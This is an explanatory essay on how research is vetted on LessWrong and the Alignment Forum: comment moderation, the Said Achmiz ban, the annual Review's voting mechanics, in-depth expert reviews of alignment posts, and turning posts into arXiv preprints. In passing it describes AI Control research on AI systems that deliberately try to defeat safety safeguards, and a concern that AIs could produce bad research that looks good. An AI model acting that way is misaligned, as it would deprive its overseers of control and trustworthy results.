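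No journal lets an author dismiss a referee this way. As safeguards, the site keeps a public log of deletions and bans, sends commenters a private copy of any deleted comment, and still lets a banned critic publish a separate post. But readers of the original post may never see that separate post.

The moderator Raymond Arnold, who posts as Raemon, defended these powers in 2023. He thought that authors should enjoy using the site, that some commenters are unbearable to one person but harmless to another, and that authors don't have to give every critic access to their audience. He accepted that writing a separate post is inconvenient, but he worried more about authors who block critics from posts that try to change the site's norms.

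LessWrong's software also limits how often heavily downvoted users can post or comment. This discourages time-wasters, but it can slow down an unpopular critic who is right.

### The ban of Said Achmiz

The longest dispute over criticism on LessWrong concerned one commenter, Said Achmiz. He had built both GreaterWrong, an alternative way of reading the site, and a website for Yudkowsky's Sequences. He was known for asking authors to define their terms or give examples, and for telling them when their answers did not satisfy him. On 22 August 2025, Habryka (2025) announced in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* that he was banning Achmiz for three years.

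Part of Habryka's case was his guess that answering a critical comment adequately takes about five times as long as writing it. A persistent critic can therefore exhaust almost any author, whatever the quality of the post, and can stop at any time without embarrassment, while the author feels obliged to continue. Achmiz thought authors were obliged to answer, and that readers should conclude that an author who did not answer a simple request for clarification was ignorant. Habryka wrote that most people on the site rejected this rule, but that authors facing the questions had no way of knowing that.

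Habryka also thought votes were making the problem worse. The first critical comment in a thread usually gets upvotes, and then fewer people vote on each reply. About three replies down, he believed, almost all the votes came from moderators and a very small group of active users with a strong interest in Achmiz's comments. Their votes counted for a lot, so an author could see each reply's score drop and assume that LessWrong as a whole disagreed. Habryka was not confident of this, because he does not look at voting data, and he said it would not have justified a ban by itself. Readers still have good reason to give little weight to scores deep in a long argument.

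The moderators had already been warning Achmiz for about eight years, and in 2023 they limited him to three comments per post per week for three months. According to Habryka, Achmiz improved for a few months and then resumed the behaviour that had led to the limit, including calling for other users to censure authors who banned him from their posts. Habryka considered appointing a panel of judges but decided to take personal responsibility. Journal editors also make many decisions alone, but they don't usually decide whether a critic may speak at all.

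Habryka credited Achmiz's comments with helping to protect LessWrong from mutual praise, which he thought professional communities tend to slide into. In 2023 Arnold had described most of those comments as reasonable and good, and said the harm came from the long exchanges that followed some of them.

On 30 May 2026 a friend of Achmiz, who had written more than a hundred posts for the site, published a long reply, *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*. The friend argued that a forum can force people to get their arguments in order only if commenters point out whatever is wrong with a post, including errors the author considers minor. The friend also noted that users had complained that criticism on LessWrong was unrewarding and beside the point, but not that it was false.

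In the reply, the friend also accused Habryka of ignoring whether Achmiz had been right. One of the disputed threads was about a post in which Benjamin Hoffman claimed that his explanation of yeast would equip a reader to make hard cider from apples. Achmiz cited cider-making instructions according to which simple methods give poor results. Habryka used the exchange to illustrate a pattern of insinuation, but the friend considered it a relevant factual objection that needed an answer, and raising such objections is part of a referee's job.

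The two sides also disagreed about whether a site-wide ban was necessary. The friend thought that authors who disliked Achmiz could ban him from their own posts, leaving him free to question everyone else. Habryka had already written, when he announced the ban, that the moderators had encouraged authors to do this and that Achmiz had attacked those who did. A month before the site-wide ban, one author had banned Achmiz, and he and others called the author a coward. The argument that followed ran to about 61,000 words.

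Both sides relied mainly on personal experience and selected threads, which cannot show how many errors Achmiz exposed or how many authors he drove away. His friend gave one example of Achmiz's criticism helping. Some years earlier, Achmiz had kept objecting by email to an analogy the friend liked until the friend cut it, which made the passage duller but clearer. But the friend had asked for that criticism, and nobody was voting on the replies.

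## The annual LessWrong Review

Karma and comments mostly reflect what readers thought of a post when it was new. Every winter since 2019, LessWrong has also asked its users to review posts from an earlier year and vote on which were most valuable. LessWrong calls the Review "kind of like our site's peer review process", though the posts are already public and a poor result does not remove them. The vote mainly decides which posts enter a permanent selection, the Best of LessWrong.

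### Why the Review waits a year

Ben Pace, a member of the LessWrong team, announced the first results in January 2020 in *2018 Review*. He wrote that the team wanted the project to give authors better long-term incentives and feedback, produce a book of the best writing from 2018, and show everyone what the community thought of particular posts and topics. The vote showed disagreement about nearly every post, since all 75 received at least five positive votes and all but one received at least one negative vote.

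Because readers vote on posts again a year later, authors have some reason to write posts that people will still be using then, not just ones that please readers for a few days. LessWrong argued for a year's delay on the grounds that the excitement has usually passed by then, while readers can still remember how an idea affected them. The EA Forum quoted this reasoning in *Effective Altruism The First Decade Forum Review* when it copied the procedure for its own older posts.

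RobertM (2025) made the case more bluntly in *Are we full of bullshit?*, which opened the review of 2024 posts. Mathematicians can check proofs and physicists can often repeat experiments, but most questions on LessWrong don't allow either. Even when a machine learning experiment is easy to repeat, it may be unclear how much the result helps answer the question behind it, such as whether AI will kill everyone. RobertM therefore thought the community needed a way to revisit the posts that had excited it and ask whether they still made sense. RobertM argued this despite being one of the team's more sceptical members, and wrote that the team argues every year about whether the Review is worth the time.

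### From nomination to the final vote

Raemon (2024), in *The 2023 LessWrong Review*, set out the three phases, which take about two months:

1. Nomination lasts two weeks. Users cast preliminary votes, and a post with at least two positive votes goes forward.
2. Discussion lasts four weeks. Users write reviews, which are a special kind of comment, and a post needs at least one to go forward.
3. The final vote lasts two weeks.

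Anyone can write a review, but only people whose accounts existed before the year under review began can vote. The organisers ask each voter to spend about 30 minutes on nominations, write a few reviews and cast at least six final votes. They encourage people to nominate posts from memory and change their votes later. The software makes voters at least skim a post's reviews before they finalise their vote on it, but they do not have to reread the post.

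The review requirement is meant to make people reconsider the post. The EA Forum adopted the same rule, and in *Decade Review Update Posts Need 1 Review to Advance* one of its staff explained that posts might otherwise advance on their original karma alone. The rule is easy to satisfy, though, because a few sentences from an admirer can count as the required review. This has been possible since the review of 2020 posts, when Raemon merged reviews with nomination comments, in which people said why they valued a post. Raemon was later unsure that the merger had been right.

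The rule also gives critics a reason to keep quiet, because the first review of a post helps it reach the final vote even if the review is negative. One user pointed out that a critic could wait for someone else to write a favourable review first, but called this annoying to organise and suggested that reviews marked as critical should not count towards the requirement. A team member added that any new review brings the post back to the front page, where people who like it may see it and vote for it. Another user asked why a post without a review from the discussion phase was eligible for the final vote on 2024 posts, so the organisers may not always apply the rule strictly.

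### What a vote costs

Each voter has 500 points. Each unit of strength added to a vote uses one more point than the unit before it, so a vote of strength *n* uses *n*(*n* + 1)/2 points. A vote of 1, which means that the post "was good", uses 1 point. A vote of 4, for a post that was quite important, uses 10, and a vote of 9, for a crucial piece of intellectual progress, uses 45. This is a form of quadratic voting, in which people can express a strong preference but must use disproportionately more points to do so.

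A voter who has read 20 of the finalists might fill in a ballot like this:

| Votes | Cost of each | Total cost | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 votes of 9 | 45 | 135 | 27 |
| 7 votes of 4 | 10 | 70 | 28 |
| 10 votes of 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| **20 votes** | | **215** | **65** |

This voter has spent less than half the budget. Raising all the 4s to 9s and four of the 1s to 4s would bring the cost to 496 points and the total strength to 112. The voter would then have much more influence without having read anything else, but the votes would no longer match the organisers' descriptions. One user objected to this during the review of 2024 posts, saying that 500 points was too many for most people and gave extra power to very active users. Voters don't gain influence this way by overspending, because the software scales their votes down.

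The software then multiplies each vote by the weight of the voter's strong vote, which depends on karma. If three users with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 karma all give a post a 9, they add 27, 54 and 81 points to its total. According to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, most long-term users have a multiplier of 8 or 9, and a few have 14. A user with a multiplier of 14 can add 56 points with a vote of 4, slightly more than the 1,000-karma user adds with a 9. A vote of 4 uses 10 of a voter's points, compared with 45 for a 9.

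Until the review of 2023 posts, votes from users with at least 1,000 karma counted three times as much as everyone else's. Raemon disliked the sudden jump at 1,000, which gave those users more power than he wanted and too little to people who had shown good judgement over many years. He also called karma "a pretty messy indicator" and did not want to rely on it too heavily. The weights may affect the results less than their size suggests. In the second Review, the organisers compared the results among high-karma users with other ways of counting and found no major differences in roughly the top ten or the top 40 to 50. Outsiders cannot repeat this comparison for recent years, because LessWrong publishes the votes without the weights applied to protect voters' anonymity.

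### Noise and tactics

In the first Review, 59 of the 430 eligible users (14 per cent) voted, and the median post received 17 votes. Pace estimated that a change of 10 to 15 points could move a post about ten places. One voter spent 465 points on a vote of −30 against *Realism about Rationality*, a post from 2018. The organisers were confident that the vote was deliberate, and it probably lowered the post's rank by 20 places or more.

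Technical mistakes also affected the vote. For the first half of the voting period, the page listed posts by number of nominations instead of in random order, and posts near the top received 15 to 30 per cent more votes than the others. The software also deducted too few points for negative votes. Pace thought both effects were small and the ranking was reliable to within about ten places. If later rankings are similarly noisy, a post that made the Best of LessWrong in 45th place may be no better than one that missed it in 55th.

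Voters can also gain by voting tactically. Suppose there are 50 finalists. Giving ten of them a 9 and ignoring the rest uses 450 points, while giving the ten an 8 and the other forty a −1 keeps the same gaps between posts and uses only 400. One nominated author admitted lowering all their votes by 2 in the first Review, partly for this reason and partly because authors could not vote for their own posts but could vote against their rivals. Another user noticed that someone interested only in AI could use a full ballot to give +1 to 250 AI posts and −1 to 250 posts on other topics. That user proposed ranking the two groups separately.

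### How many posts get through

The organisers published these figures for the two most recent Reviews. The percentages are shares of all the posts written that year.

| | Posts from 2023 | Posts from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 6,264 | 4,826 |
| Nominated | 662 (10.6%) | 671 (13.9%) |
| Reviewed, with a positive vote total | 209 (3.3%) | 196 (4.1%) |
| Selected for the Best of LessWrong | 50 (0.8%) | 50 (1.0%) |
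| People who wrote reviews | 100 | 94 |
| People who voted | 408 | 363 |
| Voters who cast the requested six votes | 161 (39% of voters) | 135 (37% of voters) |

About one post in a hundred is selected, but most of the others drop out without anyone arguing against them. About nine in ten of the posts from 2023 were never nominated. Another 453 were nominated but either received no review or ended with a vote total of zero or less. Of the 209 that had both a review and a positive total, nearly one in four was selected. A post's absence from the Best of LessWrong is therefore very weak evidence against it, particularly if it is technical and few users could have reviewed it.

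The last six Reviews opened between 1 and 5 December. On that timetable, the review of 2025 posts should open in early December 2026 and produce results around February 2027.

### What reviewers write

The organisers suggest that reviewers ask whether a post's claims are accurate, whether they can test part of it, and what further work it needs. They also ask how the post affected the reviewer's thinking and actions. Raemon's examples of a useful review mostly describe these effects. In one, the reviewer says they sent the post to about seven people and it helped them understand something. Such a review is good evidence that a post was useful, but a persuasive post that is wrong could receive the same review.

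*AI Control*, which ranked first for 2023, concerned ways to keep AI systems safe even if they deliberately try to defeat the safeguards. The alignment researcher John Wentworth responded in January 2025 with *The Case Against AI Control Research*, arguing that such work concentrates on the wrong danger. In his view, the first AIs capable of doing alignment research might never plot against anyone, but they could still produce bad research that looks good, and people might rely on it when building something much more powerful. Raemon did not fully agree, but wrote that this review had changed his views more directly than any other. Wentworth's objection concerned the importance of the research and left open whether the experiments in *AI Control* were sound.

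Authors sometimes review their own posts, and can judge them more harshly than voters did. In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one AI project could gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world even if AI progressed fairly gradually. In his January 2021 review of the post, he told voters that he had found an important flaw in one of its key arguments a few months after publishing it, and recommended leaving it out of the selection. Another author, TurnTrout, rewrote a mathematical post about why AI systems might seek power, so that voters could judge the new version. Journal authors can also publish corrections, but the Review gives forum authors a regular occasion to check their work for errors.

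Other reviews describe how a post has aged. In *AI Timelines*, a dialogue that came ninth for 2023, Kokotajlo and the researcher Ajeya Cotra disagreed about how soon very powerful AI would arrive. One reviewer wrote that most of the considerations they discussed were still important. The reviewer had originally expected very powerful AI slightly sooner than Cotra did, but had since moved about halfway (by geometric mean) towards Kokotajlo's earlier date. A much shorter review of another post described it as a neat progress update that more recent posts had largely made obsolete. That might be more useful than the post's karma to someone who found it through a search engine.

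It is less clear that reviews affect the vote much. When announcing the results for 2024, the organiser said that a review by Zack Davis had influenced their own voting, but that not many reviews had.

### What selection certifies

Voters judge posts of very different kinds by how important they were as intellectual contributions. For 2023, *AI Control* came first, a short public statement on the risk of extinction from AI came fifth, a guide to interior decorating came 27th and a piece of fiction came 30th. *Towards Monosemanticity*, an influential Anthropic paper on finding interpretable features inside a language model, came 74th and was not selected. A paper on measuring whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer ranked below a post about salt in pasta water, at 115th.

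Many voters may have valued a decorating guide more than a paper they had never read, or had read somewhere other than LessWrong. The ranking is therefore a poor way to compare a laboratory's papers with essays. A high rank also doesn't show that specialists agreed. After the first Review, the team recounted only the votes of Alignment Forum users. *Are Minimal Circuits Daemon-Free?*, a technical post about whether a very simple program could still contain something that pursues its own goals, moved up into the top ten overall.

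Even posts that rank highly in the Review may contain unchecked claims of fact. Yudkowsky's *Local Validity as a Key to Sanity and Civilization* came third in the first Review. In *Reviewing the Review*, his assessment of that Review, Raemon wrote that the post made assumptions about the world that would be hard to test. Another user had already asked whether there was evidence for them, but Raemon still hoped someone would investigate more thoroughly. He thought the work would be laborious and that LessWrong had not offered a good enough reward for it.

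Raemon worried most that people had been "ranking posts by prestige" more than by truth or usefulness. He thought the result mostly reflected truth and usefulness anyway, because the community gives prestige to true and useful posts. But one voter said they had voted heavily against an essay whose content was only mediocre, because they believed its author had written it to justify his own bad behaviour. They thought they were being asked whether the essay belonged in a public collection. Raemon replied that this was a reasonable way to use a badly designed ballot. He hoped the following year's vote would separate a post's truth, its usefulness and its effect on the site's reputation, but the ballots for 2023 and 2024 still combined everything in one number.

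In the first Review, the organisers hid authors' names from voters to limit the influence of prestige. They later stopped because they decided it was more important to help people sort through the posts quickly. Raemon noted that voters would recognise the authors anyway once they started reading.

A user commenting on the launch of the 2024 Review thought it was the wrong way to find mistakes because it looks for posts that people still like. The user proposed an "anti-review" of posts that had been popular but turned out to be false or hopelessly confused. Another user replied that people could already find posts the community no longer endorsed by comparing their original karma with the Review results. That would find some of them, but also sound posts that nobody remembered to nominate.

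### Prizes, books and prediction markets

During the first Review, Raemon argued in *Please Critique Things for the Review* that it would maintain high standards only to the extent that critics put in the effort. The team offered reviewers $2,000 in prizes, as much as it offered the top authors. Authors could withdraw their posts from scrutiny, but none did. 39 people wrote 120 reviews, or 1.6 per post, and Raemon later observed that a few of them had done most of the reviewing. Some had told him that reviewing felt like work, which he saw as a problem for a forum whose strength is making intellectual work feel like play.

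LessWrong turned the results for 2018, 2019 and 2020 into books. It filled them by working down the ranking until it ran out of space, skipping some posts that did not suit print. It now presents the winners on the site, with artwork and short summaries. The moderators can still depart from the vote. Cash prizes continued at least until the review of 2021 posts.

Since the review of 2023 posts, the main incentive for reviewers has been visibility. A review with at least 10 karma appears beside the winning post on the Best of LessWrong page, and at the top of the home page when the post is featured there. Wentworth's criticism of *AI Control* appears this way. The threshold is low, since one strong vote from a user with 100,000 karma can meet it, but the display gives critics of a winning post a good chance of reaching later readers. Readers see only the first line or so until they expand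 the review, so Raemon advises reviewers to put their most important point in the first sentence.

The team has also tried to keep people thinking about the Review throughout the year by letting them bet on the results in prediction markets. A typical example, the play-money market *Will "Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024" make the top fifty*, opened at 14 per cent and had at one point risen to 24. Traders are forecasting the community's vote, so a high price is not direct evidence that a post is correct.

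### The proposal for a separate alignment review

*Reviewing the Review* also raised the possibility of a separate review for alignment research. Raemon thought it would need more care than the general one, because the consequences for researchers' reputations would be greater. He was wary of publishing a ranking at all and preferred something closer to a survey. In the discussion that followed, he described four ways to organise it:

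1. The Alignment Forum could review only its own posts.
2. A new body representing the main approaches to alignment could run the review somewhere else.
3. The Alignment Forum could review work from the whole field, with all the major research groups taking part.
4. The Alignment Forum could review work from the whole field by its own members' standards.

Raemon preferred to have all the groups take part in a review on the Alignment Forum. He hoped that researchers who disliked arguing online would at least fill in a survey. Reviewing only the forum's own posts would be simpler, but the most important progress might be happening elsewhere, in which case the forum's users would need to know.

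A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an academic group at Berkeley, objected that the Alignment Forum did not represent the field. By this researcher's count, only two people at CHAI, one on OpenAI's safety team and one at DeepMind could be considered part of the forum. The forum mostly reflected the outlook of the rationalist community and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for theoretical work on alignment. Researchers elsewhere had different ideas about how to publish and what counted as good work. Neither side could explain well why the other's work was useful, so the researcher expected either side's ratings of the other's work to mean little.

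Newcomers might believe the ratings anyway. More people would read the results of a review than the arguments under a post, and the word "review" would give those results authority. The researcher compared the plan to having biologists decide which physics papers should be published. Raemon thought it was closer to biologists starting their own slightly odd physics journal without affecting the others. The researcher answered that alignment had no other public system of evaluation, so the first one would gain authority whether or not it deserved it.

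Another participant saw nothing wrong with one school of thought recommending outside papers to its own members, since people could argue against any mistaken judgements. The CHAI researcher did not object to such recommendations, but doubted there would be many and was more worried about rankings and critical reviews. The researcher argued that answering every mistaken judgement would take a lot of time, and that people rarely abandon the first worldview they adopt. The researcher would have supported a truly representative body, but expected that most of the people it needed would decide the review was not worth their time.

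In January 2023, the LessWrong team was still asking users to review alignment posts to help it work out what a proper alignment review would look like. The following year, it made outside research easier to include in the general Review. Users can now nominate a paper by entering its web address and briefly explaining why it matters. LessWrong's users still do the ranking, but they can rank papers by researchers who never post on either forum.

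## When experts review a post in depth

The LessWrong Review collects many short assessments. A few people have instead examined one post, or one author's work, as a referee would. These reviews found real gaps, though in one the reviewers misread the post.

### A trial of peer review in 2021

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, noticed that he mostly commented on posts close to his own work, or used them as a starting point for his own ideas. He thought that good peer review, of the kind established fields sometimes have, could dramatically improve research and help people find their way around the field. In *Reviews for the Alignment Forum* (2021), Shimi, Collman and Perret began reviewing posts to learn what peer review for AI alignment would look like. They hoped to write guidelines for an official process. Members of the LessWrong team supported the project, but it was unofficial.

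The three reviewers asked forum users which posts to review. One user offered several of their own posts and invited the reviewers to try to refute them, since any post that survived would deserve more trust. Another wanted a third opinion on a widely cited argument that they believed was wrong. They also suggested starting with the posts with the most karma, because it is more important to find flaws in posts that many readers like.

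One user objected to reviewing people in public without their permission, because academic reviews are usually private and a forum author's friends will read a public one. Shimi agreed to notify authors in future, but thought that anyone who publishes on an open research forum should value a thoughtful review.

One member of the team wrote each review and the other two approved it. The reviewer summarised the post, examined its argument and assumptions, and then asked what it contributed to the field.

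They began with Daniel Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, so 12 OOMs is a factor of a trillion. Kokotajlo asked what people could build with the AI methods of 2020 if they magically had a trillion times more computing power, and how likely the result would be to transform the world. He described five projects to help readers decide.

The question came from a forecasting model by Ajeya Cotra. She estimated how much computing power transformative AI would need with 2020's knowledge, and allowed for better methods and more computing power in later years. Her model gave a 50 per cent chance that 12 extra orders of magnitude of computing power would be enough. Kokotajlo calculated that someone who raised this to 80 per cent, but kept the shape of Cotra's estimates otherwise, should expect transformative AI by the late 2030s.

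In *Review of Fun with 12 OOMs of Compute*, Shimi, Collman and Perret (2021) found the projects worrying and broadly accepted Kokotajlo's conclusion about what they implied. But they complained that he had left too much of the argument in his references. One project, OmegaStar, was a giant version of AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game *StarCraft*, trained on a huge library of other games. A reviewer remembered that AlphaStar's designers had shaped its reward by hand, which would be impractical for so many games. The team looked it up and found that AlphaStar had learned from records of human play, which solved part of the problem. They thought the post should have explained this.

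They mainly objected that Kokotajlo had not shown that anyone could get 12 more orders of magnitude of computing power soon. They argued that this would take several hardware breakthroughs, and that the speed at which computers move data has grown much more slowly than their processing power. They admitted that they had not studied Cotra's report in full.

### What the author replied

Kokotajlo answered that he had not assumed this and did not believe it. The trillionfold increase was an upper limit. Anyone convinced that AI would need no more than that should give more probability to all the smaller amounts, including the six or so orders of magnitude that people might really achieve.

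Shimi conceded that he had misread "by" as "at" in Kokotajlo's statement that most of the probability should lie by a certain level of computing power. He still objected that if someone explains how to make a thing with a trillion dollars, we learn nothing about whether a million would be enough.

Another commenter illustrated the difficulty with two coin tosses. You score 1 if the first coin lands heads. If it lands tails, you score 2 when the second coin is heads and 3 when it is tails. The chances of scoring 1, 2 and 3 are 50, 25 and 25 per cent. If you see that the second coin is heads, a score of 3 is ruled out, and the chances of 1 and 2 are 50 per cent each, because the second coin carries no information about the first. Scaling up their original chances in proportion would wrongly give 67 and 33 per cent.

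The same could be true of AI. Someone might think a small increase in computing power will be enough only if a particular new idea works. Learning that a trillionfold increase would be enough may not change their opinion of that idea.

Kokotajlo accepted that new evidence need not raise the probability of all the remaining possibilities equally. But he thought it would be overconfident to put nearly all the probability just below 12 OOMs. He said someone who gave an 80 per cent chance that 12 OOMs would be enough should give at least 50 per cent to nine and perhaps 25 per cent to six. He acknowledged that his post had not explained how to spread the probability below 12.

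The reviewers' main objection was partly a misunderstanding, but their discussion with Kokotajlo uncovered a step he had left out, which he later explained in a separate document.

The misunderstanding continued after the discussion ended. During the LessWrong Review of posts from 2021, Raemon recommended the team's review in *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase* and quoted part of the disputed objection. Kokotajlo was dismayed, and Raemon then agreed that the review had described the post unfairly and said that ideally he would have read more of the exchange beneath it.

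Kokotajlo accepted a criticism from another reviewer, nostalgebraist. *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase* records nostalgebraist's view that the projects showed where the extra computing power would go but not what it would achieve. One of them, Amp, would test a population of about 50,000 programs over about 50,000 rounds of simulated evolution. The computing power used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was already enough to run a version with about 1,600 programs and 1,600 rounds. The post did not explain what the larger numbers would make possible.

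### The second review and the cost of reviewing

Jérémy Perret wrote the team's other review, which covered Abram Demski's *Learning Normativity*. Demski proposed that AI should learn norms from human feedback without treating any of it as fully reliable. His main example was language, which people learn without knowing all the rules. Perret objected that language has no single standard of correct use. A journalist and a novelist follow different norms, so an AI could become better than people at many kinds of writing without getting closer to one ideal.

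Perret also thought that Demski had not defined "feedback" or "process" clearly enough and should have put a technical section on a possible solution into a separate post. The review summarises the reasoning in that section without checking it step by step, so it would have been little help to someone who wanted to know whether the mathematics was right.

The series seems to have ended after two reviews. The team gave no public reason and did not report how many hours the reviews took. Raemon thought that serious reviews in general are a lot of work and fairly unrewarding, and he considered giving the team a prize of $400 to $1,000 for the first one. For comparison, evaluators at The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, mostly in the social sciences, spend a median of eight hours on each evaluation. At that rate, three reviewers would need 24 hours in total for one post,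 before answering any comments.

Reviewers who save time by skipping background reading may misunderstand a post. Kokotajlo had assumed that his readers knew Cotra's model, and the reviewers might have understood his argument if they had read her whole report. In a later discussion under *Review AI Alignment Posts*, one participant suggested that detailed checks are most useful soon after publication, while judgements of a post's wider importance can wait a couple of years.

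### Checking the natural abstractions posts

The most thorough review of this kind examined John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions. An abstraction is a short summary that keeps the information needed for prediction. Knowing a gas's temperature, for example, makes it possible to predict much of its behavior without describing each molecule. Wentworth hypothesizes that many different minds, including AI systems, will arrive at similar abstractions because of how the world is structured. If so, researchers might find human concepts inside an AI and use them to understand it or set its goals.

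In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner separated John Wentworth's project into its main claims, wrote formal proofs of several results and criticised its progress. By then, Wentworth had been working on the subject for over three years. His ideas had also been discussed at length outside the forums, in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an episode of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk research.

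One of the results was the Telephone Theorem, named after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. It concerns a chain of variables, M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on, each of which depends only on the one before. The amount of information about M₀ can only fall or stay the same at each step, so it eventually levels off. Wentworth argued that, in the limit, all the surviving information is carried by quantities that pass from one variable to the next unchanged. These conserved quantities were his candidates for natural abstractions.

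Chan wrote a formal proof of the theorem, so the theorem itself was sound. The reviewers objected that it did not support all the conclusions Wentworth wanted to draw.

One problem was that the theorem describes an infinitely long chain, while real abstractions work over finite distances. Suppose each variable is a single bit, 0 or 1, and each step has a 0.1 per cent chance of flipping it. In the limit, no information about the first bit survives. But after 100 steps the bit still has its original value about 91 per cent of the time, a useful signal that the theorem alone would not lead anyone to expect.

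Wentworth had also claimed that the conserved quantities would be small summaries, but the theorem does not guarantee this. If every variable is an exact copy of the one before, all the information survives and the summary is as large as the original.

Wentworth agreed with both criticisms. On the second, he wrote that he had been "a bit overexcited at the time" and had made too strong a claim. His intuition came from physics, where conserved quantities are often few, but he now thought it was arguably untrue in general.

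Wentworth disagreed that his definitions depend too much on how one chooses to describe the world. He argued that physics already favours variables that each describe one small region of space. One reviewer doubted this, because physicists also describe a group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from that centre, which mixes information from many places. A physicist in the comments gave Wentworth some support, noting that researchers facing a similar problem in quantum mechanics also base their choice of variables on location in space.

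The reviewers were also worried that nobody had run a major experiment, since Wentworth regarded the hypothesis as mostly a claim about the real world. He replied that he had done some simple tests on small image-recognition networks, but was trying to find the right theory quickly and would worry about defending it once he had all the pieces. He had deliberately left his proofs as sketches where he did not yet know how best to formalise an idea. The reviewer had not understood this from the posts, which gave the impression that much of the theory was finished. Other readers may have thought so too, and forum posts have no standard label to distinguish a sketch from a complete proof.

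### What happened to the theory

Wentworth later published formal results with David Lorell in *Natural Latents* (2025). They consider two agents that make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents, and ask when one agent can be sure that its latents will translate into the other's.

Their answer has two conditions, which can be illustrated with a biased coin tossed many times. Once you know the coin's bias, one toss gives you no further information about another. You can also estimate the bias from most of the tosses, even if you leave some out. A latent that meets both conditions is a "natural latent", and Wentworth and Lorell prove that the conditions are necessary and sufficient for guaranteed translation. The theorems also cover conditions that hold only approximately, which answers much of the objection about infinite limits.

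The paper does not settle the original hypothesis. Its theorems assume that the two agents already agree in their predictions, and they do not show how often real AI systems learn natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell argue intuitively that a system will often tend to use natural latents if it can store or send only a little information, or if it has to work when some of its inputs are missing. They describe the conditions as a first step.

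It is hard to know how much the 2023 review contributed to this progress. Wentworth told the reviewers that he had already spent the previous couple of months on the finite case. One reviewer later stood by the criticisms and was proud of having separated the claims, but was less sure that the review had been useful or influential. Another researcher, who had studied Wentworth's work the year before, hoped to write a careful review of it but eventually gave up and published a rough one. In it, the researcher called the technical ideas oversold and recommended the review by Chan and colleagues as the better of the two.

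### Re-examining a forecast in 2025

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and several co-authors published *AI 2027* on its own website and on LessWrong. The scenario drew on a computer model that forecast when AI would surpass the best human programmers. In June, a physicist who writes as titotal posted a long critique of the model on LessWrong, after working through its published code and comparing its curves with past data.

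The model measured AI's ability by how long a person would need to do the tasks that AI could complete. In one version, this task length kept doubling, and each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 6 months, the second takes 5.4 and the third 4.86. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 60 months, so the model predicts that AI will handle tasks of any length within five years, almost regardless of the task length it starts from.

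titotal thought the forecasters had not justified this curve, and also found that a graph they had publicised did not match the one in their model. The forecasters defended the general shape. An AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has no upper limit, they argued, so the curve ought to reach infinity at some point. They admitted several mistakes, promised to fix most of them and paid titotal $500. But they still considered such AI by 2027 a serious possibility, and disagreed with titotal about whether it had been reasonable to publish the model in that state.

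The economist Tyler Cowen called the critique excellent and took it as a reason why the authors should have submitted their work to a journal. One reader agreed, explaining that they would then have received this kind of careful criticism before publication. That is possible, but only if the journal had found a referee willing to go through the code.

### How a later reader finds the critique

All these reviewers chose their own subjects. Shimi's team wanted to design a review process, while the others examined work already well known. Raemon noticed that Kokotajlo's post on computing power had received far more than its share of attention from reviewers. When Shimi asked for suggestions in 2021, one person offered a post of their own that had never received any feedback.

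Someone reading a post may not know that a good critique of it exists. *Circuits in Superposition* has the clearest solution, a notice at the top of the post. Wentworth admitted his overstatement in a comment under the critique, where readers of his own posts are unlikely to look.

A notice is also harder to place when the criticism concerns years of work. Wentworth had written so many posts on natural abstractions that the reviewers added a guide to the most important ones, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*. He would have needed to decide which posts relied on a disputed claim and put a warning on each.

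Below each post, LessWrong links to other posts that mention it, but it does not separate criticism from approval. Even critics can miss earlier criticism. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a later attack on Wentworth's hypothesis, was almost finished when someone pointed out another post that had already made many of the same points.

Directories can help readers find critiques. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a guide to alignment research, has a place for critiques next to its list of results. For a post that no directory covers, a reader can search for its title with "review" or "critique" and look through the author's later work. The replies to any critique are also worth reading. Kokotajlo, for example, answered his reviewers only in the comments.

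## Turning a post into a preprint

Most people who check a forum post already read LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. An author who wants other researchers to find and cite the work can also submit it to arXiv, the main preprint server for machine learning. In 2022, forum users debated how often alignment researchers should use arXiv, and several reported how long submitting had taken them. arXiv has since tightened its rules and now considers some kinds of post only after they have passed peer review elsewhere.

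### The argument for arXiv

One LessWrong user argued in 2022 that many posts on the two sites could easily be on arXiv. Academic search engines index arXiv papers and researchers can cite them in the usual way, so people outside the alignment community would be more likely to read the work, build on it or find mistakes in it. Each citation would also bring more readers, some of whom would cite the paper themselves. The user still thought most LessWrong posts should stay on LessWrong.

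Others added further reasons. A former research consultant had written evidence summaries for decision makers in government and industry, and had almost always left out anything that Google Scholar or a publication repository did not index. Another user pointed out that some authors would rather not signal that they belong to a group outsiders find slightly odd.

The best example in the discussion was a paper on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people aim for it. Scott Garrabrant wrote a forum post that sorted the ways this can happen. David Manheim pushed to make it a paper, which was cited 7 times in its first year and about 50 more times by 2022. Two other papers that Manheim had helped put on arXiv the previous year had no recorded citations yet.

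### What conversion costs

Uploading a finished paper to arXiv is quick, but turning a post into a paper takes much longer. One participant with 28 papers on arXiv usually needed less than 15 minutes per upload, though none of those papers was in computer science.

Issa Rice spent perhaps less than 20 hours writing a post on why people work on agent foundations, not counting the reading and thinking, most of which he had done for another project. He then logged 89 hours converting it into a preprint. His co-author, Manheim, put in another 20 to 60 hours and was surprised that the total was probably closer to 150. Much of this time went on extra writing, figures and citations, which improved the paper, but some went on changing to a more scholarly style and struggling with margins, which didn't.

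Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, suggested that researchers should usually not post work to arXiv if it took less than 300 hours. He reported that moderators had warned some professors that they would probably reject papers no better than an undergraduate team project. He also thought alignment researchers who wanted to reach the wider field should avoid annoying the moderators with half-formed ideas.

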